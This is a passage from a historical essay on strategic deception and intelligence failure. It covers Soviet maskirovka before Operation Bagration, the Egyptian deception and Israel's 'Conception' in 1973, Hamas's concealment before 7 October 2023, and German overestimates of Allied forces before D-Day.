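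It is easier to show that the belief changed Stalin's decisions. Marshal Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar, and General Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, tried to mobilise and deploy the army fully, but he blocked them. He let German aircraft fly reconnaissance deep into Soviet territory to avoid provoking a war. Gorodetsky interprets the deployment of troops right up to the border as a show of force meant to deter Hitler. The Germans broke through these troops on the first morning, encircled hundreds of thousands of them, and destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground.

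An army on full alert would surely have saved some of those aircraft, but it might still have lost the early battles because it was short of equipment and experienced officers. Gorodetsky even finds it hard to think of a safe alternative to Stalin's policy. Anderson thinks that goes too far, since Stalin himself caused some of the trouble with Britain.

Stalin misjudged German plans again in 1942, according to Pirnie. That spring he expected the Germans to renew their advance on Moscow and took their preparations in Ukraine for a feint. The Germans encouraged this belief with Operation Kreml, a sham offensive against Moscow, which Rein's *Weaving the Tangled Web* (2018) covers in a chapter. Pirnie's account is hard to reconcile with Whaley's count of captured documents, which lists the German plan for that summer's offensive as the only genuine set that a victim accepted.

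### Maskirovka

Soviet doctrine on deception was well developed long before the Red Army could make much use of it. Fandom's *Russian military deception* quotes the historian David Glantz, who says a 1924 directive required deception to be active, natural, varied and continuous. The army's 1939 regulations used the word maskirovka for concealment, simulation, misinformation and feints. A commander was supposed to include maskirovka in his first decision about an operation, so that his staff would build the plan around it. New regulations in 1943 made it a command responsibility.

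Soviet battalions and divisions mainly practised concealment. Armies and fronts (groups of armies) planned deceptions for their own operations, and the general staff planned them for whole campaigns. The Red Army had no permanent deception staff like Dudley Clarke's in Cairo. For a large operation, the chief of staff might instead pick a small group of officers, usually led by someone from the operations staff, who already knew the real plan.

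Early Soviet deceptions had mixed results. In July 1942 two fronts west of Moscow used more than 800 dummy weapons and vehicles to simulate forces in the wrong place, but the real attack made slow progress. Radio deceptions often failed too. FM 90-2 reports that the Soviets sent them about once a fortnight without other support, and that the Germans exposed them by checking them against aerial photographs and agents' reports.

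The Soviets did much better at Stalingrad that November. They brought troops up at night, and five of the 22 bridges that one front built over the Don were decoys to draw German fire. On 6 November Foreign Armies East, the German army intelligence branch that studied the Soviet Union, predicted that the main Soviet attack would be against Army Group Centre, hundreds of miles to the north. That army group had been fighting defensive battles all autumn, and the Soviets did attack it on 25 November, but by then they had already broken through on both sides of Stalingrad, where the Germans had badly underestimated them.

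### What the Germans expected in 1944

By the spring of 1944 the Red Army had retaken most of Ukraine, and the Germans expected the next offensive to come in the south, where the recent fighting had been. *Analysis of Deep Attack Operations* (Connor, 1987) gives their reasons for thinking Belorussia would stay quiet. Army Group Centre had defended itself there successfully all winter. The ground was bad for large armoured forces, and in April the Soviets lacked the numerical superiority they liked to have before attacking. Above all, the Germans used the location of the Soviet tank armies to predict the next offensive, and in April all five were in Ukraine.

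These were good reasons. Connor reports that a Soviet commission met that month and considered continuing south into the Balkans or striking north from Ukraine to the Baltic. German intelligence had identified both possibilities. The commission rejected the Balkans because an advance there led away from Germany and would leave powerful German forces on its flank, and it rejected the drive to the Baltic because that seemed beyond the Red Army's strength. An attack in Belorussia promised a less decisive result at first, but the commission thought it feasible. Stalin approved the choice by 12 April. As far as Connor's account shows, the Germans' expectation of an attack elsewhere was not the reason the Soviets chose Belorussia.

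The Germans placed their armour accordingly. About 60% of the Eastern Front lay north of the Pripet Marshes, the swamp that separates Belorussia from Ukraine, but they kept only 10 to 15% of the front's mobile divisions there. On 20 May Hitler moved LVI Panzer Corps from Army Group Centre to Army Group North Ukraine, and on 22 June its two armoured divisions were at Kovel, just to the south. Pirnie calls the corps Army Group Centre's only mobile reserve, while Connor lists one armoured and one motorised division still in reserve after it left. Even so, the whole army group had at most about 400 tanks and assault guns, and perhaps as few as 200.

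### The orders before Operation Bagration

Henrik Lunde writes that only five or six officers working on the plan knew about the operation. On 3 May the general staff ordered two fronts far from Belorussia to simulate troop concentrations, the 3rd Baltic Front near Pskov in the north and the 3rd Ukrainian Front, with eight or nine simulated divisions, near the Moldavian border in the south. The southern front had to protect its dummy tanks and guns with real anti-aircraft fire and fighter patrols, then photograph the result from the air to check that it looked right.

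The four fronts that would really attack received their orders on 29 May. Troops could march only at night, and had to camouflage themselves by day and avoid civilians. Small groups could move in daylight if the weather was too bad for flying. Newly arrived units kept radio silence, and their pilots did not fly over German territory. Anti-aircraft batteries were not to mass their fire on a lone reconnaissance aircraft, because so many guns would have shown there was something to protect. In the sectors where they would attack, front-line troops built field fortifications and laid false minefields to look as if they were preparing to defend.

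Moving the 5th Guards Tank Army north was the hardest part, because the Germans were watching for such a move. The front it left behind set up five false concentration areas for tanks and twelve for artillery, with dummy fuel and ammunition dumps. Soldiers made tread marks and broadcast engine noise. Radio operators kept transmitting from a script the tank army's staff had left them, including some messages deliberately encoded badly enough for the Germans to read. German agents did report some of the mock-ups, so Pirnie thinks this part was not entirely effective. But on 22 June the Germans still thought the tank army was in Romania, so they seem to have learned that some of the tanks were fake without working out where the real ones had gone.

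The dates show how much of the German error came before the deception:

| Date in 1944 | Soviet side | German side |
|---|---|---|
| April | Stalin approves an offensive in Belorussia | Intelligence finds all five tank armies in Ukraine |
| Early May | General staff orders false concentrations in the north and south | Foreign Armies East predicts attacks towards the Baltic and, more probably, the Balkans |
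| 12 May | | It adds a secondary attack towards Lvov, in western Ukraine |
| 20 May | | Hitler moves LVI Panzer Corps south |
| 29 May | High command orders night marches and radio silence | Armies in Belorussia are starting to detect preparations |
| 5–15 June | Period set for the false concentrations | Those armies are still reporting preparations |
| 20 June | | High command still expects the main attack in the south |
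| 22–24 June | The fronts attack on different days | |
| 28 June | | High command recognises that the Soviets are heading for Minsk |

Hitler moved the panzer corps more than two weeks before the false concentrations were due to begin and nine days before the concealment order. Pirnie says false intelligence led him to move it, but the tank armies' real position in Ukraine explains the move well enough. Three of them were still there in June, opposite Lvov, waiting to attack. The Soviets planned a series of offensives from north to south, so the threat to Ukraine was real, and an attack there would follow Bagration within weeks. The most persuasive part of the deception was therefore true, and the Germans were wrong mainly about which attack would come first and how heavy it would be.

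### What German intelligence saw and missed

The Soviets only partly hid the offensive. They sent about 5,000 trains to the fronts involved, at 90 to 100 a day. The German Third Panzer Army saw an attack coming south-east of Vitebsk, the Fourth Army predicted attacks on its own front, and the Ninth Army found two build-ups opposite it. Army Group Centre's intelligence staff warned that the offensive would be more than a diversion. Pirnie concludes that these headquarters correctly predicted most of the attack locations and the general timing.

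The Germans badly underestimated Soviet strength. By Glantz's figures, they identified only three of ten Soviet tank corps and estimated that they faced 400 to 1,100 tanks when there were more than 5,000. They missed the arrival of the 5th Guards Tank Army and the 6th Guards and 28th Armies, and thought the 2nd Guards and 51st Armies were still in the Crimea.

These gaps are the best evidence that the deception mattered. The Germans expected quiet in Belorussia partly because the Soviets lacked the superiority needed to attack there. That was true in April but false by late June, so an accurate count of Soviet forces would have removed a main reason for the forecast, and finding the 5th Guards Tank Army would have weakened another. Concealment kept the staff from learning that its facts were out of date. The National Interest's *Operation Bagration* mentions two other contributing factors: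 the weakness of the Luftwaffe, which should have photographed the build-up, and the Soviets' success in rooting out German spies.

Even with better information, the staff might have reached the wrong conclusion. In June Foreign Armies East dismissed the activity opposite Army Group Centre as an apparent deception, and it kept to its forecast despite clear evidence that the Soviets were massing aircraft there. Commanders everywhere on the front were asking for the same few reserves, and the Allies had just landed in Normandy, so a commander who wanted tanks needed very convincing evidence. The Germans had also caught the Soviets in so many crude deceptions that another one would have seemed plausible.

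Pirnie puts German losses at about 25 divisions and 350,000 men, and the Hoover Institution counts 28 of 34 divisions destroyed in the three armies attacked. It is much harder to say how many of these men and divisions a correct forecast would have saved. By Connor's figures, the Soviets outnumbered the Germans overall by three to one in men and ten to one in tanks and assault guns, and by even more in men where they broke through. Bringing back LVI Panzer Corps would have slowed the Soviet advance. A timely retreat would probably have saved more, but Hitler insisted on holding all his ground, and forbade his generals even to prepare defensive lines in the rear because he feared they would be tempted to retreat to them. He might have refused a retreat whatever his intelligence officers had told him.

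### A ruler and a staff

Stalin could overrule anybody, and no other office in Moscow could correct him. The Germans had several headquarters studying the same front, and some of them were largely right. This did not help much, because Hitler and the high command decided how to use the reserves and could treat the armies' reports as local worries. The professional German staff gave better reasons for its forecast than Stalin had for expecting an ultimatum, and those reasons made it confident.

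The two targets needed different kinds of deception. Stalin had a mistaken theory of how Hitler would behave, and he could see the German army on his border, so the Germans had to supply him with harmless explanations for it. A sham invasion with five landing barges took them little effort, and Stalin's own suspicions made him ready to believe such explanations. The German staff of 1944 had drawn a sensible conclusion from facts that were about to change. The Soviets had to keep it from noticing the change, which took strict discipline from hundreds of thousands of men over several weeks.

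Neither deceiver seems to have had a source like Ultra, which showed the British what the Germans believed. Pirnie found no evidence of a comparable Soviet source, and writes that the Soviets played to German attitudes "consciously or not". The Soviets knew roughly what the Germans expected from where the German tanks were. Some of the match between the deception and what the Germans already believed may have been luck, or the result of a plan the Soviets had chosen for other reasons, so Bagration is a less deliberate use of Magruder's principle than Fortitude was.

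In December 1944, six months later, the Soviets tried a more difficult deception. They were preparing to attack from the Sandomierz bridgehead on the Vistula, in Poland, and wanted the Germans to expect the attack elsewhere. They put real fighters, artillery batteries and several rifle battalions among the dummies, and sent fifteen officers to arrange billets for units that were never coming, so that German agents would hear of it. Pirnie rates the deception only a partial success. The Red Army was presumably no less skilled than it had been in June, but the Germans could see that the bridgehead was the best place to attack from, and this time their expectation was correct.

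## Israel surprised in 1973 and 2023: deception that fitted an official assumption

Before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence made much the same mistake as the German staff in 1944 by keeping a once-sound forecast after the facts behind it had changed. On 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal and Syria attacked on the Golan Heights, both to recover land that Israel had captured in 1967. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, sent thousands of attackers into southern Israel. Official inquiries into both surprises compared what Israeli officers had expected with the warnings they had received.

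### The Conception

The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the 1973 surprise, found that intelligence officers had clung to an assumption known as the Conception. They believed Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse its main airfields. They also believed Syria would launch an all-out attack only if Egypt attacked at the same time.

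Israel's assumption that Egypt would not go to war again without a stronger air force, known as the Conception, was better founded than Stalin's expectation of an ultimatum. In 1967 the Israeli air force had destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground. Israel also had a source close to Egypt's leaders. Ahron Bregman's *Israel's Wars, 1947–1993* traces the Conception to documents that Ashraf Marwan, Nasser's son-in-law and an aide to Presidents Nasser and Sadat, passed to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the Conception as a flexible working assumption of a kind that governments have to make all the time.

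In October 1972 Sadat stopped waiting for the bombers and decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had. His army would cross the canal, hold a strip of the far bank under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, and so force a negotiation. He replaced his war minister, who had objected, with Ahmad Ismail. Israeli analysts were still right that Egypt lacked the bombers, but for the last eleven months before the war they could not use this to predict when Egypt would attack. The commission concluded that the Conception had in practice become obsolete.

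### The Egyptian deception

Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War*, an Egyptian account, dates the start of the deception plan to Ismail's appointment on 26 October 1972. Sadat wanted deception to make up for Israel's military and technological lead. The plan was to suggest that Egypt did not intend to fight in the foreseeable future, although Sadat had spent 1971 and 1972 saying that it would. Those empty threats probably helped him, because many foreign observers had already decided he was bluffing.

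In July 1972 Sadat expelled about 15,000 Soviet experts, and Israeli and American analysts took this as further proof that he would not go to war. The expulsion fitted the Conception because only the Soviet Union was likely to supply the aircraft it assumed he needed. Sadat seems to have had a real quarrel with Moscow and made use of it later. He was angry with the Soviet leaders, and he expelled their experts three months before the deception plan began, though some writers count the expulsion as part of the deception.

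The final build-up looked like an exercise. Egypt regularly held large manoeuvres and had called up and released reservists about twenty times in 1973. According to the Egyptian newspaper Watani, the army used another exercise as a pretext for going on its highest alert, and moved men and equipment in various directions to confuse Israeli observers. On 2 October, warships left to block shipping to Israel at the Bab al-Mandeb strait, at the mouth of the Red Sea, but Egypt announced that they were going to Southeast Asia for maintenance. Soldiers kept fishing and swimming in the canal, and two days before the attack the army sent some of its reservists home.

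Few Egyptians had to pretend, because hardly any knew that a war was coming. On 4 October at least 93% of Egypt's officers were unaware of it, according to Agranat Commission records described in The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. Israelis watching or overhearing them would have found men who sincerely believed they were on an exercise. The Egyptians had a real army, so they only had to misrepresent its purpose, while the British had needed invented sub-agents and scripted radio traffic to simulate Patton's army group.

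Egyptian accounts of this come largely from people with reputations to protect. Sadat and his chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, published accounts of the war, and Al Majalla notes that they blamed each other for a gap between two Egyptian armies that the Israelis exploited. Hesketh's warning about deceivers who claim too much credit also applies to these accounts.

### The spring alert and the promise of warning

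In the spring of 1973 Israel received reports, some of them from Marwan, that Egypt would attack in May. Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on alert anyway, and the alert lasted into August without an attack.

The alert had been expensive, which made another harder to justify. It also made Zeira's judgement look more trustworthy. Sadat later wrote that he had staged the spring alarm, but it may have been a real plan that he postponed, like many of the operations in Whaley's collection. The Israelis could not tell which, and in either case the alarm made them less likely to act on the next warning.

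Heuer describes a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five surprise attacks, including the 1973 attack on Israel. In all five, analysts dismissed specific signs of an attack because they conflicted with long-held assumptions, so Ben-Zvi made the common recommendation to give such signs more weight. Heuer objected that Ben-Zvi had left out the cases in which analysts were right to dismiss them. Israeli analysts had rightly dismissed such signs five months before the 1973 attack.

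By October the repeated call-ups had given the Israelis reasonable statistical grounds to expect that the next one would not mean war. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate an event's probability, adds one to the number of times the event has happened, adds two to the number of times it could have happened, and divides the first by the second. After twenty call-ups and no war, the chance that the next one means war is 1 in 22, or about 5%. An officer could fairly call that a low probability, but whether to mobilise also depended on how much harm each mistake would do. If being caught unprepared would harm Israel more than 22 times as much as a needless mobilisation, it should have mobilised even at 5%.

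Zeira had made that risk seem acceptable by promising that he would always give enough warning for an orderly call-up of the reserves, on which Israel's defence depended. If he could do that, Israel would lose nothing by waiting. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, yet the army had based its defence plans on it and had no properly detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. The Conception explains why Israeli officers thought war unlikely, but Zeira's promise better explains why they did so little in case they were wrong.

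### Whether Israel needed deceiving in 1973

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the failure: the Conception, the promise of warning, and the misreading of many reports in the last days before the war. It also concluded that the enemy had misled the army "under the guise of an exercise". Elazar testified, as quoted by Ynetnews, that he had not expected the exercise to turn into a war because military intelligence was so certain. Its officers had seen such exercises before and had told Prime Minister Golda Meir what this one would include.

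The exercise must have helped, because Egyptian forces at the front were larger than ever before and the analysts needed some explanation for them. The analysts also judged the Syrian build-up to be defensive, although the commission mentions no Syrian exercise that could have suggested this. The Egyptian cover story could have misled them about Syria too, because under the Conception they expected Syria not to attack as long as they thought Egypt was only exercising. Their mistake about Syria was therefore not necessarily self-deception.

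Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 failure, puts more of the blame on Zeira. He told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people in military intelligence had warned of the danger and that Zeira ignored them. If so, Egypt's deception failed to convince many people in military intelligence, but succeeded because Zeira, who headed it, still believed the Conception. The commission took a similar view, describing him as an officer of outstanding ability who made unqualified decisions and acted as the final arbiter of intelligence in Israel. It also faulted him for not using additional means of collection that might have revealed more.

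American intelligence made the same mistake, as Cohen and Davis (2012) describe in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*. Its analysts thought an Arab attack would be illogical because Israel was so much stronger. Rezk partly disagrees in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur ‘intelligence failure’*. Using declassified papers and interviews, she argues that British and American analysts understood Sadat's intentions very well and went wrong mainly by underestimating the Egyptian army. In both accounts, the foreign analysts' main error concerned the military balance, and the exercise story had little to do with that. This suggests that much of the surprise would have happened even with a poorer deception, although the Americans were also hearing Israeli assessments, so their error was not fully independent.

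Bregman makes a much larger claim for Egyptian deception, arguing that Marwan became a double agent and that Sadat sent him to meet the head of Mossad in London just before the war to mislead Israel about the hour of the attack. Israel did get the hour wrong. At about 4.30 on the morning of 6 October, Zeira reported that war would begin at 18.00, but it began at about 14.00.

But this would have been a strange deception, because the warning finally convinced Zeira that war was coming that day, and Meir ordered full mobilisation. Garbo's warning on D-Day suited the British because it told the Germans almost nothing they could use. Marwan's gave the Israelis more than nine hours' notice and was wrong about the time of the attack by only four hours. It is simpler to suppose that he was an honest spy who had the wrong hour. His earlier documents could also have been accurate and still have misled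 Israel once Sadat changed his mind.

The belief clearly affected decisions. The commission thought Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the beginning of that week, and an extensive one by the morning of 5 October. By then the analysts had begun to lose confidence, but they still rated war as unlikely. Its effect on the fighting is harder to isolate. Even after the warning on Saturday morning, the tanks near the canal were not where the existing plan required, and the southern commander had no clear orders. Israel eventually drove the attackers back, but lost many lives. An earlier call-up would surely have saved some of them, but part of the damage came from mistakes made after the deception had ended.

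### What Israel believed about Hamas

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) began publishing its inquiries into the 2023 attack in February 2025. One of them, described in The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, examined what the IDF and the government had believed about Gaza since 2014. They thought Hamas did not want a large war and that better living conditions would give it more reason to keep the peace. After the fighting of 2021, they also thought they had deterred Hamas. They saw rockets as the main threat and trusted a high-tech border fence to stop raids, although it was not designed to stop an invasion. They also assumed intelligence would give early warning of an attack, as Zeira had promised fifty years before.

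Much of what Hamas did fitted this assumption. It negotiated for better conditions in Gaza and publicly sought a ceasefire. It largely stayed out of Israel's fighting with Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, in 2022 and 2023. In the month before the attack, it revived protests along the fence. Investigators later concluded that these had been cover for planting explosives. Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports that the last 24 hours before the attack were completely quiet and that intelligence officers did not find this suspicious.

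According to an English summary that the army gave to NPR, quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), Hamas "systematically employed deception tactics that reinforced this perception". This wording is close to Magruder's principle. But the quoted sentence begins "In hindsight", and hindsight makes it tempting to treat everything Hamas did before the attack as part of a plan.

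Some of the quiet had causes other than deception. Zitun reports that the Covid pandemic delayed the attack by two years while Hamas spent its resources on public health, and this lulled the Israelis further. Hamas may also have wanted money and work for Gaza for their own sake while it prepared for war. It openly declared its general aim of destroying Israel, and it produced a television series with scenes very like the later attack.

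The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Can Israel Really learn from its Mistakes?* points out that Israeli analysts took the quiet as a sign that Hamas was deterred. But Hamas would have kept quiet whether it was deterred or preparing a surprise, so the quiet should hardly have changed their estimate. They seem to have counted it as support for what they already thought. The deception took much less effort than the Allies put into Fortitude, since Hamas mostly had to avoid giving the Israelis a reason to reconsider.

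### The plan that Israel held

Israel had Hamas's plan of attack for years. Shin Bet, the domestic security service, learned of it as early as 2018 but did not consider it a realistic threat, according to Michigan Public (2025). Military intelligence, which called the plan "Jericho Wall", also had a version in 2018 and obtained a more detailed one in May 2022.

Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* describes how Israel's military handled the Hamas attack plan, drawing partly on testimony to a panel under Roni Numa, a retired general. Most senior officers saw the plan as a guide to the kind of force Hamas wanted to build. It described a far larger attack than Southern Command's worst case, which was several dozen men attacking at six to eight points. In November 2022 a Southern Command document of about 60 pages gave one page to a large attack above ground, which it called a "raid". Some officers who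 reviewed the plan in the final year did not know that Israel had first found it in 2018. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, said he learned of it only after the attack.

In Whaley's collection, victims who obtained genuine plans usually dismissed them as deliberate fakes. The Israelis accepted that Hamas had written the plan but did not believe that Hamas would or could carry it out. A deceiver whose real plan falls into enemy hands may still be safe if the enemy thinks he is incapable of carrying it out.

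Some people did take the plan seriously. In July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's operations division, ordered preparations based on it, but Ynetnews reports that nothing followed. He had concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only through deception. In the weeks before the attack an intelligence sergeant known as "V" warned that Hamas had practised the plan. IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes the sergeant's email as saying "It is no longer a plan only on paper". The training was useful evidence because a group that only wanted to look strong on paper had less reason to rehearse. But only two or three junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could act on the plan.

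### Where the inquiries put the blame

Sami Turgeman, another retired general, led a committee that reviewed the army's investigations. Israel National News lists the six main causes it identified in November 2025, and all six are Israeli failures. The army's own investigators said more about deception:

| Inquiry | Attributed to Hamas deception | Attributed to Israeli assumptions and methods |
|---|---|---|
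| IDF, on its view of Gaza | Efforts to reach understandings with Israel, which suggested that Hamas did not want war | No proper attempt to ask where the army might be wrong, and too much confidence in the fence |
| Military intelligence | Public ceasefire efforts during secret preparations, and the revived border protests | Analysts looked for explanations that fitted the prevailing view, and avoided debate |
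| Turgeman committee | Not among its six main causes | A mistaken picture of Hamas, neglect of "Jericho Wall", and poor decisions on the night of the attack, among others |

Turgeman's committee stressed that army units already had high-quality information that could have led to an alert if analysts had handled it properly, so the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence. The Israelis rejected the plan in 2018, before the quiet of 2022 and 2023, so the restraint in those years can only have helped maintain an existing belief. The border protests are a better example of deliberate deception, because they hid a specific preparation.

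Confidence in the fence also led the army to station fewer troops along it. Sources familiar with the Numa panel's discussions told Ynetnews that Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its commanders had known how long Hamas had been developing the plan. A few extra companies would have improved the chances of protecting some of the villages near the border, though they might not have stopped the thousands of attackers, who killed nearly 1,200 people.

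These inquiries dealt with soldiers and intelligence officers, and the Numa panel's mandate also excludes political leaders. An independent state commission could examine the government's part. *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 the Israeli parliament voted 65 to 50 to give preliminary approval to a bill creating such a commission. The bill needs three more readings to become law.

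The government contributed to the surprise because the belief that Hamas wanted quiet was convenient for it. If the belief was true, Israel could leave Hamas in charge of Gaza without either a peace agreement or a war of conquest. Stein (2024) argues in *Bringing Politics Back In* that psychology and organisation explain only part of the surprise. It is hard to tell how far Israeli leaders expected Hamas to stay quiet and how far they hoped it would, because both led to the same conclusion. They did not act out of fear. In 2023, as in 1973, the deception reassured its target, so these cases are better evidence about keeping a leader calm than about frightening him.

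### Reforms that were already in place

The Agranat Commission had criticised the government's reliance on one body, the army's intelligence branch, for every assessment it received. Afterwards the Foreign Ministry set up its own research department, and military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit to challenge its conclusions. But five years later, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, the state comptroller, who had sat on the commission, reported that conditions in the army were the same as in 1973.

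Stein finds that many of the reforms were still part of military routines when Hamas attacked. By then Shin Bet and military intelligence could each assess the plan, and both dismissed it. A second service adds little protection if it starts from the same assumption as the first. In September 2023 the army also set up "red teams", groups assigned to challenge its assumptions about Hamas. They reported at the end of that month and largely agreed that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, was pragmatic and did not want to escalate.

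Bar-Joseph thinks the 2023 failure was worse in that most of the directorate was wrong along with its chief, whereas in 1973 Zeira overruled people who saw the danger. Milshtein adds that Israeli leaders were at least urgently discussing a possible attack on the eve of the 1973 war.

Hacohen (2020) warned in *The Yom Kippur War* that a failure on the scale of 1973 could happen again despite the army's efforts to correct its mistakes. Most Israelis thought otherwise. At events for the war's fiftieth anniversary, shortly before Hamas attacked, senior defence officials said that intelligence work had fundamentally changed. After the attack, army investigators recommended a mechanism for questioning the army's assumptions, although it had set up the devil's advocate unit for that purpose after 1973.

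## How the target's own intelligence services strengthened the deception

Israel's red teams endorsed the mistake they were supposed to catch. Intelligence services can also make a mistake worse as they pass it upwards, because the people who handle a report want to please superiors, beat rivals and protect sources. A deceiver benefits from this without having to arrange it, and often without knowing about it.

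### How many divisions the Germans counted

Foreign Armies West, von Roenne's office, greatly overestimated the Allied forces in Britain before D-Day. Podliska and colleagues report that it counted between 75 and 90 divisions in April and May 1944, and they blame double agents and bureaucratic rivalry for the overestimate. Osprey Publishing's *Allied Deception Prior to D Day* gives the office's last estimate before the landings, for 31 May, as 79 divisions and 20 separate brigades.

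The true figure depends on what one counts. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, takes his numbers from Michael Howard's official history of British deception, while Osprey's number is closer to the 37 divisions that Eisenhower commanded:

| Date in 1944 | German estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|
| January | 55 | 37 (Tavares) |
| May | 79 | 52 (Tavares) or about 38 (Osprey Publishing) |

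The larger figure for May might include British divisions that were training or defending the country and could not have joined an invasion. Hitler needed to know how many divisions could land in France, so 38 is probably the better comparison, and by that standard the German estimate was double the real number.

The deceivers supplied many of the extra divisions, but the Germans also contributed some. Tavares writes that the British learned from Ultra that the Germans already believed there was a full British army in the north, with an American corps attached. Garbo's network then reported that a British Fourth Army had its headquarters in Edinburgh. A German analyst would have thought a spy on the spot had confirmed his estimate, but the British had read that estimate and sent it back to him.

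Some exaggerations came from outside von Roenne's office. In January the high command told Hitler that the Allies had enough landing ships to put 25 divisions ashore in each wave, according to Podliska and colleagues. In May, Foreign Armies West counted enough shipping for only 16½.

### The story that von Roenne doubled his figures

A well-known story gives a different reason for the overestimate. Anthony Cave Brown's *Bodyguard of Lies* (1975), which Bowen reviewed for the CIA in *Bodyguard of Lies by Anthony Cave Brown*, brought it to a wide public. According to the story, the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, gained the upper hand over military intelligence early in 1944. Von Roenne then discovered that the SD was halving his estimates before passing them on. His assistant persuaded the reluctant von Roenne to double them so that the halved figures would be correct. Then the SD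 stopped halving, and the doubled figures went through to Hitler.

Bowen thinks the story would explain a lot "if true", but he warns that Cave Brown relied on secondary sources and on interviews long after the war, saw few official records until he had written most of the book, and made many errors of detail. Cave Brown also suggests that the assistant may have been a British agent, which is another reason for caution.

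The numbers don't fit the story well either. If 79 was a doubled figure, the office's honest estimate in May must have been about 40. That is 15 fewer than the Germans had counted in January, even though American troops had kept arriving. Von Roenne might already have been doubling his figures in January, but then his honest estimate would have been about 28, well below the true number. He would also have started before the SD supposedly gave him a reason.

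Foreign Armies West also estimated where the divisions were, and its map for 31 May, which Osprey Publishing describes, placed all but six of the 79. To double an honest count, von Roenne would have had to invent locations for most of the forty extra divisions, and other officers could have compared those locations with reports from agents and radio intercepts. It is also unclear how the SD could have edited his figures, since he worked for the army staff and the SD belonged to Himmler's separate organisation.

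A milder version, in which nobody made up numbers, could still be true. An officer who expects a rival to cut his numbers has less reason to strike out a doubtful division. He also has a more ordinary reason to keep it, because his superiors would blame him far more for missing a real division than for listing one that never came. Either motive would have made Foreign Armies West more willing to accept the deceivers' inventions.

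Back to Normandy's *Alexis Baron von Roenne* gives a third explanation: von Roenne hated the Nazis and from 1943 deliberately exaggerated the size of the Allied forces to mislead Hitler. It also says that the deception fooled him and that he was convinced the fictitious Fourth Army existed. He could have believed in some false divisions and knowingly added others, but his politics are not evidence that he did. The regime executed him in October 1944 after the plot to kill Hitler, so he was never able to give his own account safely.

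These explanations give von Roenne different motives. In Cave Brown's story, he reported a false number so that Hitler would receive a true one, while in the anti-Nazi version he wanted Hitler to be wrong. If he was just reluctant to delete doubtful units, he deceived nobody. The estimate of 79 would be the same in all three cases, and it was close to the figure Hitler gave Oshima.

### Why Abwehr officers stood by their agents

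Many of the reports that Foreign Armies West used came from the Abwehr, whose officers had a personal stake in them. In *The Double-Cross System*, Masterman (1972) explains that any Abwehr officer could recruit and run an agent. The officer's prestige, and presumably his income, depended on the agent's reputation. When Berlin or a rival doubted an agent, the officer who ran him was always his chief defender.

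The British noticed this partly through their failures. They put promising men in the Germans' way, such as an Englishman with German relatives and an apparent grudge against his government, but the Germans almost never recruited them. Yet the Germans would go to great lengths for a second-rate agent they had found themselves. Masterman concluded that a German spymaster's only requirement was that he had discovered the agent himself.

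Money strengthened the German officers' attachment to their agents. In 1941 a double agent called Tricycle told the Germans in Lisbon about a fictitious theatrical agent in London, a rich man who feared that Britain would lose the war and wanted to move his savings to America. Tricycle said that if the Germans paid him in dollars, the man would give £20,000 in London to anyone they named. They named Tate, who was also working for MI5. Abwehr officials seem to have kept a good share of the dollars, and whenever Berlin became suspicious of Tricycle, the officers in Portugal defended him.

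Reports also lost detail on their way up. The spymaster often forwarded them without studying them closely and might not say which agent had sent them. Headquarters therefore seldom knew a case well enough to spot a contradiction, and the one officer who did would suffer most if he found one.

The Germans could have checked their agents by sending new ones, but their trust in the old ones discouraged this. Tavares says the Abwehr stopped trying to infiltrate agents into England after 1942, in part because it thought it already had reliable people there. MI5 ran double agents partly for this reason, hoping that an enemy who felt well supplied with news would not bother to build a second network.

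The Germans trusted Garbo even before MI5 employed him. Over nine months in Lisbon he sent the Abwehr 39 invented reports, using a map, a guidebook to England and two reference books on naval and military matters. The Abwehr went on trusting him even after he reported a large, nonexistent convoy sailing from Liverpool to Malta, which Ultra showed German U-boats preparing to intercept.

Masterman thought British case officers were prone to this weakness as well as German ones. They could become obsessed with their own agents and lose sight of the system as a whole. MI5 controlled all its agents centrally, so someone above the case officer knew enough to overrule him.

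### The agent MI5 could not expose

In 1941 MI5 tried to make the Germans see through one of its double agents, Scruffy. He was a Belgian seaman who had arrived that September with good secret ink and an address in Lisbon to write to. MI5 pretended that he was working on a coasting vessel, had someone else impersonate him, and filled his messages with blatant mistakes. It wanted the Germans to conclude that the British ran double agents very badly, and therefore that agents who made no such mistakes were genuine. But the Germans noticed nothing wrong, and MI5 had to drop the case.

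Heuer used this case to show how people explain away contrary evidence. He separates such mental habits from biases that come from self-interest or a person's role in an organisation. But Masterman tells the story right after describing how spymasters defended their agents for prestige and profit, so it is weaker evidence for Heuer's psychological explanation than it looks. The Germans may have trusted Scruffy because they could not see the mistakes, or because the people whose jobs depended on him did not want to see them.

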